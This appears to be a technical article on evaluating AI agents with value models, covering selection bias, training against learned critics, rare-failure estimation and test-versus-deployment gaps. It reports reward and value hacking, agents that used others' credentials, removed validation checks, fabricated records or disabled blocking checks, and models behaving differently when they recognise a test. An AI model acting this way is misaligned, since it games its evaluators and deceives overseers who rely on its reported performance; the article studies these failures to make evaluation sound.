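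An evaluator can correct for luck from the environment or the user when these are simulated. When a simulation's rules are too complicated to write out, White and Bowling suggest treating each call to its random-number generator as a chance event. If a language model plays the user, the evaluator can sample more replies from it, just as with the agent's actions. Luck from real websites and real users has to remain in the score.

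### Predicting every run and completing a random sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need for probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023, and later work such as *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) builds on it. Applied to agents, the method predicts the outcome of every run but completes only a random sample. The average error on the completed runs then corrects the average prediction:

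estimate = average V over all N runs + average (z − V) over the m completed runs

Suppose the model's predictions for 800 runs average 0.42. The evaluator completes 200 of these runs, chosen at random, and finds that the predictions exceed the outcomes by 0.03 on average. The corrected estimate is 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39.

The estimate is unbiased because the average error in a random sample is, on average, the error over all the runs. Adding it to the average prediction cancels the predictions and leaves the average outcome. For a calibrated model, the standard error is about:

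√( Var(z − V)/m + Var(V)/N )

Better predictions make the first term smaller. The table compares two kinds of prediction for the example, using assumed correlations between predictions and outcomes. The other assumptions are that every run lasts 100 steps and that cost depends on how much text the agent reads, so the first half of a run costs a quarter of the whole.

| Predictions based on | Correlation | Standard error | Complete runs with equal precision | Cost in complete runs |
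|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (200 complete runs only) | – | 3.4 points | 200 | 200 |
| The task alone | 0.7 | 2.7 points | 316 | 200 |
| The first half of each run | 0.8 | 2.5 points | 385 | 350 |

When the same correction for easy and hard tasks is applied with a pool of 800 tasks, predictions from the task alone are more efficient than predictions made partway through a run, because the agent doesn't have to start the other 600 tasks. Running it halfway on those 600 takes as much compute as 150 more complete runs but adds only as much precision as 69 would. Predictions made partway through a run are therefore worthwhile only if they are much more accurate than predictions from the task, or if the late steps take an unusually large amount of compute.

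The evaluator must choose at random which runs to complete. Suppose half the runs are short, and the model is right on average for those but overestimates the long ones by six points. A random sample will show an average error of about −0.03. An evaluator who completes only the short runs to save money will find no average error and report 0.42. Early stopping has a similar problem because the runs that finish are those with uncertain classifier predictions, and their outcomes don't show how often the confident predictions were wrong.

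Replacing chosen runs that crash or become expensive with easier ones can also bias the estimate, because the sample is no longer random. The evaluator should apply the correction even when it looks statistically insignificant. With 200 completed runs and a correlation of 0.8, the correction has a standard error of about two points, so an error of −0.03 could be chance, but omitting the correction would restore whatever bias the model has.

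The evaluator can give some runs a higher chance of being completed than others. For example, the evaluator might complete a random half of the runs with doubtful predictions and a random tenth of those with confident ones, then multiply the prediction errors by 2 and 10 respectively, add them up, and divide by the total number of runs. The doubly robust estimator has the same form, but its weights can become very large over a long run. Here the evaluator sets the probabilities, so no weight exceeds 10. Every run must have some chance of being completed, even if its outcome looks certain.

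Kim and Sandholm's rule applies here too. If the value model trains on the completed runs, it may memorize their outcomes. Its errors on those runs will then be close to zero, so the correction will be too, and the estimate will stay near 0.42.

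## Choosing runs or training agents by predicted value

Developers also use value models to decide which run to keep, which action to take next or which behaviour to reinforce. As in Q-learning, picking the highest estimate favours overestimates, so the chosen estimate tends to be too high even if the estimates are right on average.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a value model scores 16 unfinished runs that each have a 50% chance of success, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest of 16 such errors averages 1.77 standard deviations, or about 0.18, so the model gives the highest-scoring run about a 68% chance of success on average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, identify this effect with the "optimizer's curse" that Smith and Winkler described in 2006.

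If the runs differ in quality, the winner also tends to be better than average. When true values and errors are both normally distributed, the share of the winner's lead that is real is:

real share = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e that of the errors. If both are 0.10, the winner scores 0.25 above the average run, and half of that lead is real. Choosing it raises the chance of success from 50% to 62.5%, but its score promises 75%. A developer therefore has to measure the gain on the outcomes of the chosen runs.

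Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored higher on a small set of questions. The final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. Using more questions reduced these errors because they came from small test sets.

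A value model's errors can also be systematic, and then averaging more scores from the same model doesn't help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model whose average error on past data can be arbitrarily small, yet the option it ranks highest achieves nothing. A larger set of runs is more likely to include one that the model badly overrates. If one run in 100 is a failure that the model scores near 1, 16 runs will include at least one such failure 15% of the time, and 100 runs will include one 63% of the time.

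*Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that the usual accuracy measures average over ordinary outputs, but selection depends on the few with the highest scores. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that selection favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores more as the number of candidates grew. Choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the top one, helped only modestly.

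### Choosing among finished runs

Choosing one of several finished runs can solve a task only if at least one of them passed, so the success rate can't exceed the share of tasks with a passing run. Zainullina and colleagues ran their agents five times on each of 50 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Verified and, for each task, kept the run whose last action their critic scored highest.

Two studies used language models as judges on all 500 tasks. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) chose among eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which the agent's own model chose among three attempts. The last column of the table shows how much of the possible gain each method achieved.

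| Agent | Attempts | Average attempt passes | Chosen attempt passes | At least one passes | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 22.8% | 32.3% | 41.8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 22.0% | 34.0% | 46.0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% | 21% |

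For GPT-5.4 nano, 89% of the tasks still unsolved had no passing attempt to choose, so a better judge could have added little. The agents, judges and numbers of attempts all differ, so the table doesn't show which judging method is best.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 100,000 coding runs to predict whether a finished run had solved its task. Using this model to choose among 32 attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes chose worse as the number of attempts grew. Shum and colleagues explain that more attempts bring more unfamiliar runs, and a single failed run with a mistakenly high score is enough to make the model choose wrongly.

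### Choosing actions during a run

In one-step lookahead, a critic picks each action from several proposals. The agent executes only the chosen action, so the method needs no saved copies of the environment. It can also help the agent reach solutions that it rarely finds on its own.

Choosing among four proposals at each step raised the average success rate of Zainullina and colleagues' Qwen agent from 22.8% to 32.4%. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 41.8% to 51.2%. Also choosing among ten finished runs raised the success rate to 44.1%. On the full benchmark, with eight proposals per step and 15 runs, the agent solved 40.8% of tasks, a record for open-weight models at the time.

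The gains levelled off at eight proposals, and the critic's scores for failed runs rose when it guided the agent. Zainullina and colleagues call this value hacking. Choosing at every step is likely to cause it, because this can take an agent much further from the critic's training data than choosing among finished runs. Picking one of 15 runs can make a given run at most 15 times as likely. Picking one of four actions can make an action four times as likely, so after 20 steps a sequence of actions can be up to about a trillion times as likely.

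Lookahead can work even if the critic is wrong about many actions. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that the new policy is at least as good as the old one if its chosen actions have a non-negative advantage under the old policy, on average over the states the new policy visits. Choosing good actions on prefixes from the old policy's runs therefore doesn't guarantee that the new policy will be at least as good.

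Bhandari and colleagues used language models without special training to choose among four or eight proposed actions on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and report accuracy gains of 5–10%. The choosing models solved 82% and 88% of the tasks on their own, while the agents solved 47% and 73%, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge of how to solve the task.

Zou and colleagues reduced the cost by training a small model to check each proposed action and ask for alternatives only when the action scored low, which happened at 3.4% of steps. MiniMax-M2.7's success rate rose from 75.5% to 77.2% at 9% higher cost, not counting the cost of running the small model. The gain is uncertain, since the reported spreads were 1.4 points without the checks and 0.9 with them. The team also chose the score threshold using 202 of the same 500 tasks, which could inflate the result. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash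 also gained 1.7 points without a threshold tuned for it.

In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) guide closed models, whose weights a developer can't change. They train a value model on earlier runs and run 15 new attempts in parallel. At a few chosen steps, they draw a new set of 15 from the current attempts, giving more weight to those whose estimated value has risen. This tends to copy promising attempts and drop poor ones. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1.

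| Environment | Model | One run | Best of 15 separate runs | Best of 15 guided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

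In the last two columns, the best run was selected using the environment's real reward, so the value model's contribution is only the difference between them. A user without access to that reward would do worse. Guidance lowered GPT-5.1's score in TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suggest that its runs were too similar for the value model to distinguish, so the procedure dropped some good ones.

### Training against the value model

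Training can exploit a value model's errors much more than selection can. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs use a trick that the model scores at 0.95 but that always fails. The model scores all other runs at 0.4, which is their true success rate. Its average estimate is 0.41 and the true overall success rate is 0.40, so a check on the agent's ordinary runs would show almost no error.

A developer then trains the agent to raise its score, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Hwang and colleagues give the standard formula for the best possible result of such training:

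new probability of a run ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. With β = 0.1, the trick becomes about 245 times as likely relative to other runs, and its share grows from 1% to 71%. The average predicted value rises from 0.41 to 0.79, while the true success rate falls from 0.40 to 0.12. Choosing the best of 16 runs from the original agent would have picked the trick only 15% of the time.

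Estimates for unfinished runs can also become outdated during training, because each update changes the agent's policy. Suppose the old agent recovered from a failing test 20% of the time and the new one recovers 60% of the time. A value model that was accurate for the old agent would still give an unfinished run with a failing test a value of 0.2, which could discourage the new agent from running tests that reveal bugs.

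In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested training a language model against a fixed value model. They took a critic from ordinary training on mathematics problems, froze it and used its score as the only reward. The critic recognized correct answers well, with an AUROC of 0.96 on the language model's own responses. But it gave longer responses lower scores, even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, and a language model trained on the raw score stopped reasoning.

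With the score corrected only for length, the trained model at first did better than one trained on real outcomes, but then lost the gain. Training held up only when Li and colleagues also converted the corrected score to a pass or fail, so that raising it beyond the cut-off earned no extra reward. This version matched training on real outcomes, but it learned from single mathematics answers of at most 5,120 tokens, much shorter than most agent episodes.

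Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers for coding agents, which improved the choice among finished runs by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when they used each as a training reward, the first led to steady improvement and the second made training collapse. In a later experiment, an agent trained only on the final verifier's scores solved 31.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 15.0% for one trained on a poorly calibrated verifier.

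Scores and real results also come apart when the reward isn't a value model:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions using a grader's checklist. The score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the checklist score kept rising to 72%.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained a search agent with a hand-built reward for searching, citing sources and formatting as well as for correct answers. The training score rose between steps 500 and 1,000, but accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.
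- In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent's reward for good intermediate steps rose after update 30, while its reward for the finished video fell.

### What slows the decline

The most direct remedy is to keep real outcomes in the reward. Shum and colleagues added their verifier's score to the test result, and the trained agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained with the test result alone. SCALE similarly adds its critic's credit to an outcome-based signal.

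Even a few real outcomes can help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on its own judgments of its answers, and accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. Including the correct answer in the judging prompt for 10% of the questions, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. The video-editing study instead reduced the weight of the intermediate reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of its task types, the agent then scored 0.568, compared with 0.559 for one trained only on outcomes, so the intermediate reward made little difference.

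A developer can also retrain the value model on the agent's new runs, including failures that it scored highly. Zainullina and colleagues recommend several rounds of retraining for critics that guide search. Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* warns that this is expensive because each round needs new runs with known outcomes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the divergence, but each round helps less than the one before.

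The developer can notice the problem in time by regularly running the current agent to the end on held-out tasks and comparing the average estimate with the success rate. With 100 runs, the success rate has a standard error of at most five percentage points, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.12 in the example would be obvious. Stored runs from the original agent wouldn't reveal the problem, because only 1% of them use the trick.

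An overall success rate can hide a fault that is becoming more common. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training a robot against a learned reward could raise both its success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object. The reward model distinguished successes from failures well overall, which hid its weakness on this kind of failure.

### When the right order is enough

A value model's probabilities don't need to be accurate for selection when the candidates are attempts at the same task, the developer has to keep exactly one, and nobody treats the winner's score as a forecast. In that case only the order of the scores matters, so a model that misjudges the difficulty of a task can still choose well among attempts at it.

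If a score is compared with a threshold, for example to decide whether to make another attempt, it must have a consistent meaning across tasks as well as rank runs correctly. The ranking also has to be right among the top candidates, which a good overall AUROC doesn't guarantee. Nebius compared two critics that classified runs very differently. One accepted most good runs but also many bad ones, and the other rejected more of both. They were about equally good at picking a successful run.

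Training depends on more than which attempt scores highest. With methods such as GRPO, adding the same amount to the score of every attempt at a task doesn't change the update, but the update does depend on the differences between all the scores. Shum and colleagues' two verifiers were equally useful for picking the best attempt, but the one that made training collapse had a lower AUROC (0.67 compared with 0.76) and a calibration error almost three times as large. Because it was worse on both measures, the experiment doesn't show whether poor ranking or poor calibration caused the collapse. A verifier that ranks attempts correctly at the start may also stop doing so as training changes the agent.

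### Why the final test must be separate

Once a developer has used a value model to select or train an agent, the model's scores can't be used to measure that agent's performance. In the example of the trick, the model would predict a 79% success rate for an agent that passes 12% of the time. Stopping runs early based on the model's confident predictions would record many failures as passes. Prediction-powered inference would still be unbiased, but with predictions this poor, its basic form would give a noisier estimate than the completed runs alone.

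Real outcomes can also become biased if the developer uses them to choose a version. Suppose 16 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 40%, and the developer tests each on 100 separate runs. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the highest will be about 8.7 points too high on average. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last versions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

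The final evaluation therefore needs tasks that the developer has not used to train the value model or the agent, or to choose a version. The developer should run the agent to the end of each task, with any selection method it will use in practice, and score it on the real outcomes. If the agent was trained on a particular checker's verdicts, the evaluation also needs a different checker or a manual audit.

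## Rare failures and behaviour that differs outside tests

A few hundred runs are enough to tell a success rate of 40% from one of 60%, but they can easily miss a harm that occurs once in a thousand runs, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. Here the outcome z is 1 if the harm occurs, and the value of a prefix is the probability that the run will end in it.

### What runs without a failure can show

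If a failure has probability p in each independent run, the chance that n runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000, a set of 500 runs contains no failure 61% of the time. If an evaluator sees no failures in 500 runs, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is about 0.6%, the solution to (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n. The costs in the table use the prices per task from the first section.

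| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Cost at $1.50 per run | Cost at $48 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | $750 | $24,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $4,500 | $144,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | $4.5 million | $144 million |

Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than putting an upper bound on it. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the rate requires about 100 observed failures, which takes about 100,000 runs if the rate is 1 in 1,000.

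A value model trained on 500 runs without a failure can't improve on these limits. Every prefix has the label 0, so predicting 0 everywhere minimizes the training loss. A real network may predict 0.0003, but that number depends on its design and training and isn't evidence about the harm. The usual accuracy measures don't expose the problem. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a constant forecast of 0 has an excellent Brier score of 0.001, and AUROC is undefined without at least one failure. Runs that contain a few failures of one type may teach the model to recognize that type, but they add no evidence about types they don't contain.

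In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that the ideal score for a prefix is the probability that the failure will follow. At the start of the run, that score is the failure rate, so learning it from ordinary runs is as hard as estimating the failure rate directly. A rough estimate of the score can still be useful for choosing which runs to carry out, as long as the final result is calculated from the real outcomes of those runs.

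### Failure predictors trained on weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid robot. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell over about once in 110,000 episodes. Ordinary evaluation would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. But the robot had fallen far more often earlier in training, and the team already had those records.

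In one study, researchers trained a network to predict failure from the starting condition, such as the position of a robot's joints, and from the agent's stage of training. The network could therefore learn from earlier, weaker versions of the agent which starts were difficult, and use this to predict when the final version would fail. To find a failure, the researchers drew many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

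Estimating the failure rate requires a correction, because the chosen starts are harder than usual. With f(x) as the predicted chance of failure from start x, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a start x from the ordinary distribution and keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise, draw again.
2. Run the agent from x and record c = 1 for a failure or 0 for none.
3. After n runs, calculate Z, the average of √f(x) over a large number of ordinary starts. This takes no further runs.
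4. Estimate the failure rate as (Z/n) Σ c/√f(x).

Dividing by √f(x) applies an importance weight, so a failure counts for less if the method was more likely to pick its starting condition. The estimate is unbiased as long as the predictor's score is above zero wherever the agent can fail. Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root gives the lowest variance when the predictor is exact.

Suppose 1% of starts are hard and have a 9% chance of failure, while the rest have a 0.01% chance. The overall failure rate is then about 1 in 1,000. With an exact predictor, the method keeps hard starts with probability 0.3 and easy ones with probability 0.01, so the average probability of keeping a start, Z, is 0.0129. Hard starts then make up 23% of the runs instead of 1%, and about one run in 48 fails. Each failure from a hard start has a weight of 0.043 and each failure from an easy start has a weight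 of 1.29, so the weighted failure rate is again about 1 in 1,000. This method needs about a sixth as many runs as ordinary sampling for the same precision.

The experiments used the humanoid and a simulated racing car that fails if it hits a wall. The rows on finding a failure show the median over five agents. The rows on estimating the failure rate show how many episodes it took to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

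| Task | Ordinary sampling | With the predictor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Estimation gains less than search because it has to sample every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. Time also fell by a smaller factor than the number of episodes did, because training the humanoid's predictor took 70 minutes. Including that time, finding a failure was 61 times faster.

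The predictor doesn't have to be calibrated, because only the relative scores matter, as when a critic chooses among attempts at one task. If every score is too high by the same factor, the method still chooses the same mix of starts, and the factor cancels from the estimate.

Feng and colleagues used a related approach for automated vehicles in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were likely to cause a crash. Most moments in ordinary driving are irrelevant to crashes, so the team removed them from the training data and joined the critical ones together. Importance weights correct for how much more often the trained cars behave dangerously than human drivers do. The team reports evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

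### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Importance splitting uses a different idea, which is to save runs that have come part of the way to a failure and continue each of them several times. It writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(harm) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(harm | last stage)

For an agent that might delete a production database, the stages could be obtaining an administrator's password, connecting to the database and issuing the delete command. The algorithm is:

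1. Start N runs and let each continue until it reaches the first stage or ends.
2. Record the fraction that reached the stage and discard the others.
3. Draw N copies at random from the saved states of the surviving runs.
4. Continue the copies until they reach the next stage or end, and repeat from step 2 until the final stage is the harm itself.
5. Multiply the recorded fractions.

Suppose N is 100, and 12 of the first 100 runs obtain the password, 9 of the next 100 connect to the database, and 10 of the last 100 delete it. The estimate is 0.12 × 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.00108, or about 1 in 930. Copying runs doesn't inflate the estimate, because each of the 100 copies after the first stage represents only 0.0012 of the original probability.

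If the true probability of each stage is 0.1, and every saved state at a stage has the same chance of reaching the next, the standard error is about 54% of the true rate. Estimating the rate directly with the same precision would take about 3,400 complete runs, and 300 complete runs would have a 74% chance of containing no deletion. In practice, the saved states differ and copies of the same state share its history, so the advantage over complete runs is smaller. The evaluator must also be able to restore the environment exactly, which is often difficult for language agents.

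When a harm has no obvious stages, a score can define them. Adaptive multilevel splitting sets each threshold from the scores of the current runs, for example so that a fixed share of them survives. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied this to the internal activations of small language models to estimate how often random inputs would produce a given token. The method samples from a fitted approximation to the distribution of activations, so its estimates are unbiased only to the extent that the approximation is right.

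*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many responses in parallel. At intervals, the method pauses generation, sorts the unfinished responses into groups, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Each response has a weight, and changing the number of responses in a group does not change the group's total weight.

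For example, suppose 95 of 100 unfinished responses look harmless and 5 look worrying, each with a weight of 0.01. After the step, 50 copies share the harmless group's weight of 0.95, and 50 share the worrying group's 0.05, so each worrying copy weighs 0.001. If 10 worrying copies and no others end in harm, the estimated probability of harm is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. Without the extra copies, the evaluator would expect to see only one harmful response.

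The result is unbiased however the algorithm groups the prefixes, but good groups contain prefixes with similar chances of ending in harm, so a perfect value model would be the ideal tool for forming them. Liu and colleagues formed groups using the language model's internal activations early in the response and a harm score later. On a story-writing task in which a small model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 responses, the best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Using the harm score throughout required more than twice as many samples as direct sampling, and grouping at random required more than five times as many. A harm score measures what the text already contains, which can be a poor predictor of how it will continue.

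Even with the best version, one estimate from 14,336 samples had a standard deviation larger than the probability being estimated. Halving the number of runs required does little for an evaluator who needs a hundred times more runs than the budget allows.

### Sampling from altered language models

Larger speed-ups come from making the model itself more likely to fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They sample answers from this version and use importance weights to correct for the change.

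Angell and colleagues keep the weights from varying too much by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by having the unsafe version write the opening and the original model finish. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Direct sampling shows that testing one answer per question can miss rare failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

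The probability of a harmful answer also depended heavily on wording. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%. A failure rate therefore applies only to the mix of requests that the evaluator sampled. If 1% of real requests have such a high-risk wording, the chance that 300 requests include at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%.

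Yang and colleagues change the model's weights instead. They train it with a search signal that rises as the failure becomes more likely, and penalize it for moving too far from the original model. For events with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including training. With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

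Each of these events was the appearance of a chosen token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, so the team could calculate its true probability precisely. The gain was smaller for more complicated events, at most 35-fold for three tokens in a set order and 11-fold for three tokens in any order. For an event that occurs about once in 400 texts, the method used almost 60 times as much compute as direct sampling when training was included.

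*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work on rare events in language models as still at an early stage. All these experiments used texts rather than agents with tools. Methods that change the model will probably have more trouble with long episodes, because their importance weights multiply over every token. Splitting avoids these weights by always sampling from the original agent, but the evaluator must be able to restore the environment to an earlier state.

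### Failures that the search does not expect

A search guided by known failures can miss a new kind of failure. Suppose that, in the example with hard and easy starts, one start in 1,000 always leads to a type of failure that the weaker agents never had. The predictor treats these starts as easy and gives them a score of 0.0001. The true failure rate is now 2 in 1,000, but 56% of evaluations with 750 runs will include none of the new failures, and their estimates will typically be near 1 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling would miss the new failures slightly less often, in 47% of evaluations.

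The method is still unbiased, because in the other evaluations each new failure adds a large amount to the estimate. This is little help to a developer who runs only one evaluation. If the predictor gave these starts a score of exactly zero, the method would never select them and the estimate would also be biased.

Weaker versions may also fail for different reasons than the final agent. An early coding agent might delete the wrong folder because it misreads a path, while a later one reads paths correctly but disables a check that blocks its progress. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier agents'. Rerunning the final agent from starts where it failed during training has a similar weakness, because the agent may have learned to handle those starts.

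Yang and colleagues distinguish two faults in the search signal for altered models. A signal that also rewards harmless behaviour wastes samples. For instance, rewarding every attempt at a delete command will produce some attempts that lack the necessary permissions. A signal that leaves out some routes to the harm is worse, because training then makes those routes even rarer. The observed importance weights can look stable because the samples contain no failures from those routes.

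Changing the definition of harm has the same effect. Liu and colleagues generated samples for one definition of toxic text, then reused them for a broader one. Two methods that sampled from an altered distribution underestimated the probability of toxic text under the broader definition by about 60%. The best versions of the splitting method were within about 2%, because the method had continued to sample ordinary text from the original model.

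An evaluator can limit the harm from poor guidance by using half the runs for ordinary sampling. Uesato and colleagues recommend using the ordinary estimate if those runs contain at least several failures and the guided estimate otherwise. This takes at most twice as many runs as ordinary sampling alone. For an unknown type of failure, the upper bound on the failure rate still depends on the number of ordinary runs. If 375 of them produce no failures, the rate could still be as high as 0.8%.

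A less structured search can find failures that nobody had listed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour in other models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks and fabricated records. Such cases prove that a failure is possible, but evaluators can't estimate its rate from them unless they also know how often ordinary use produces the same situations.

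### Agents that recognize tests

All these methods estimate how often an agent fails in the test environment. If the agent recognizes the environment as a test and acts differently there, even a perfect estimate can be wrong for real use.

A model may be able to recognize a test without usually doing so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined both the ability and the tendency in four models. In its simulations, the model works as a research assistant at an AI company.

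OpenAI tested whether six models respected warnings, then looked for similar situations in anonymized records of its coding tool, Codex. Infobae reports that every model respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, and that the models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones. The difference in behaviour is the opposite of what people usually fear, which is that models behave better in tests.

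The models' interpretation of the test seems to have affected their behaviour. They respected the warning in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in only 23% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the text. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so other differences may explain some of the gap between the two.

A gap between test and real behaviour would be more dangerous if the agent did worse in real use. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1 in 10,000 episodes when it suspects a test and in 1 in 100 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test episodes and 10% of real ones, it causes harm in about 1 in 2,000 test episodes and 1 in 111 real ones. Running more tests would only make the estimate of the test rate more precise. A value model trained on the test episodes would learn that same rate, so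 comparing its estimates with new test runs would not reveal the higher rate in real use.

An evaluator might use only the test episodes in which the agent's reasoning doesn't mention a test. If those are 4% of 500 episodes, only 20 remain, and 20 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 14%. Those 20 episodes may also be unusual in other ways, and the agent may have suspected a test without mentioning it.

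Making tests more realistic helps, but they have to keep improving as models do. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Infobae adds that this applies even to simulations built from real conversations, because models can detect them from inconsistencies in the simulated tool replies.

Tests can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, though it compared only six models. But a comparison doesn't show how large the gap is between any one model's test results and its results in real use, and that gap may be different for a new model.

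### Sampling real use

Only episodes from real use can show how much an agent's behaviour differs outside tests, and a value model can help choose which of those episodes people should review. Suppose a developer has records of a million episodes. The model flags the 1,000 most suspicious, and reviewers check all of those plus a random 3,000 of the rest. They find 40 harmful episodes among the 1,000 flagged and none in the random sample.

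The developer then knows of 40 harmful episodes in the million. But finding no harmful episodes in a random sample of 3,000 is compatible with a rate of 0.1%, so the other 999,000 could contain up to about 1,000 more. One harmful episode in the sample would have represented about 333 among the 999,000. Without the sample, the developer could not have set any limit on the harm the value model had missed.

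The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize harm when they see it, which may become harder. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Developers get this evidence only after the agent has acted in the real world. They can reduce the risk by releasing the agent to a small group first, with permissions that prevent irreversible actions. The failure rate may change when they lift these restrictions, because the agent can then take actions that were blocked before.
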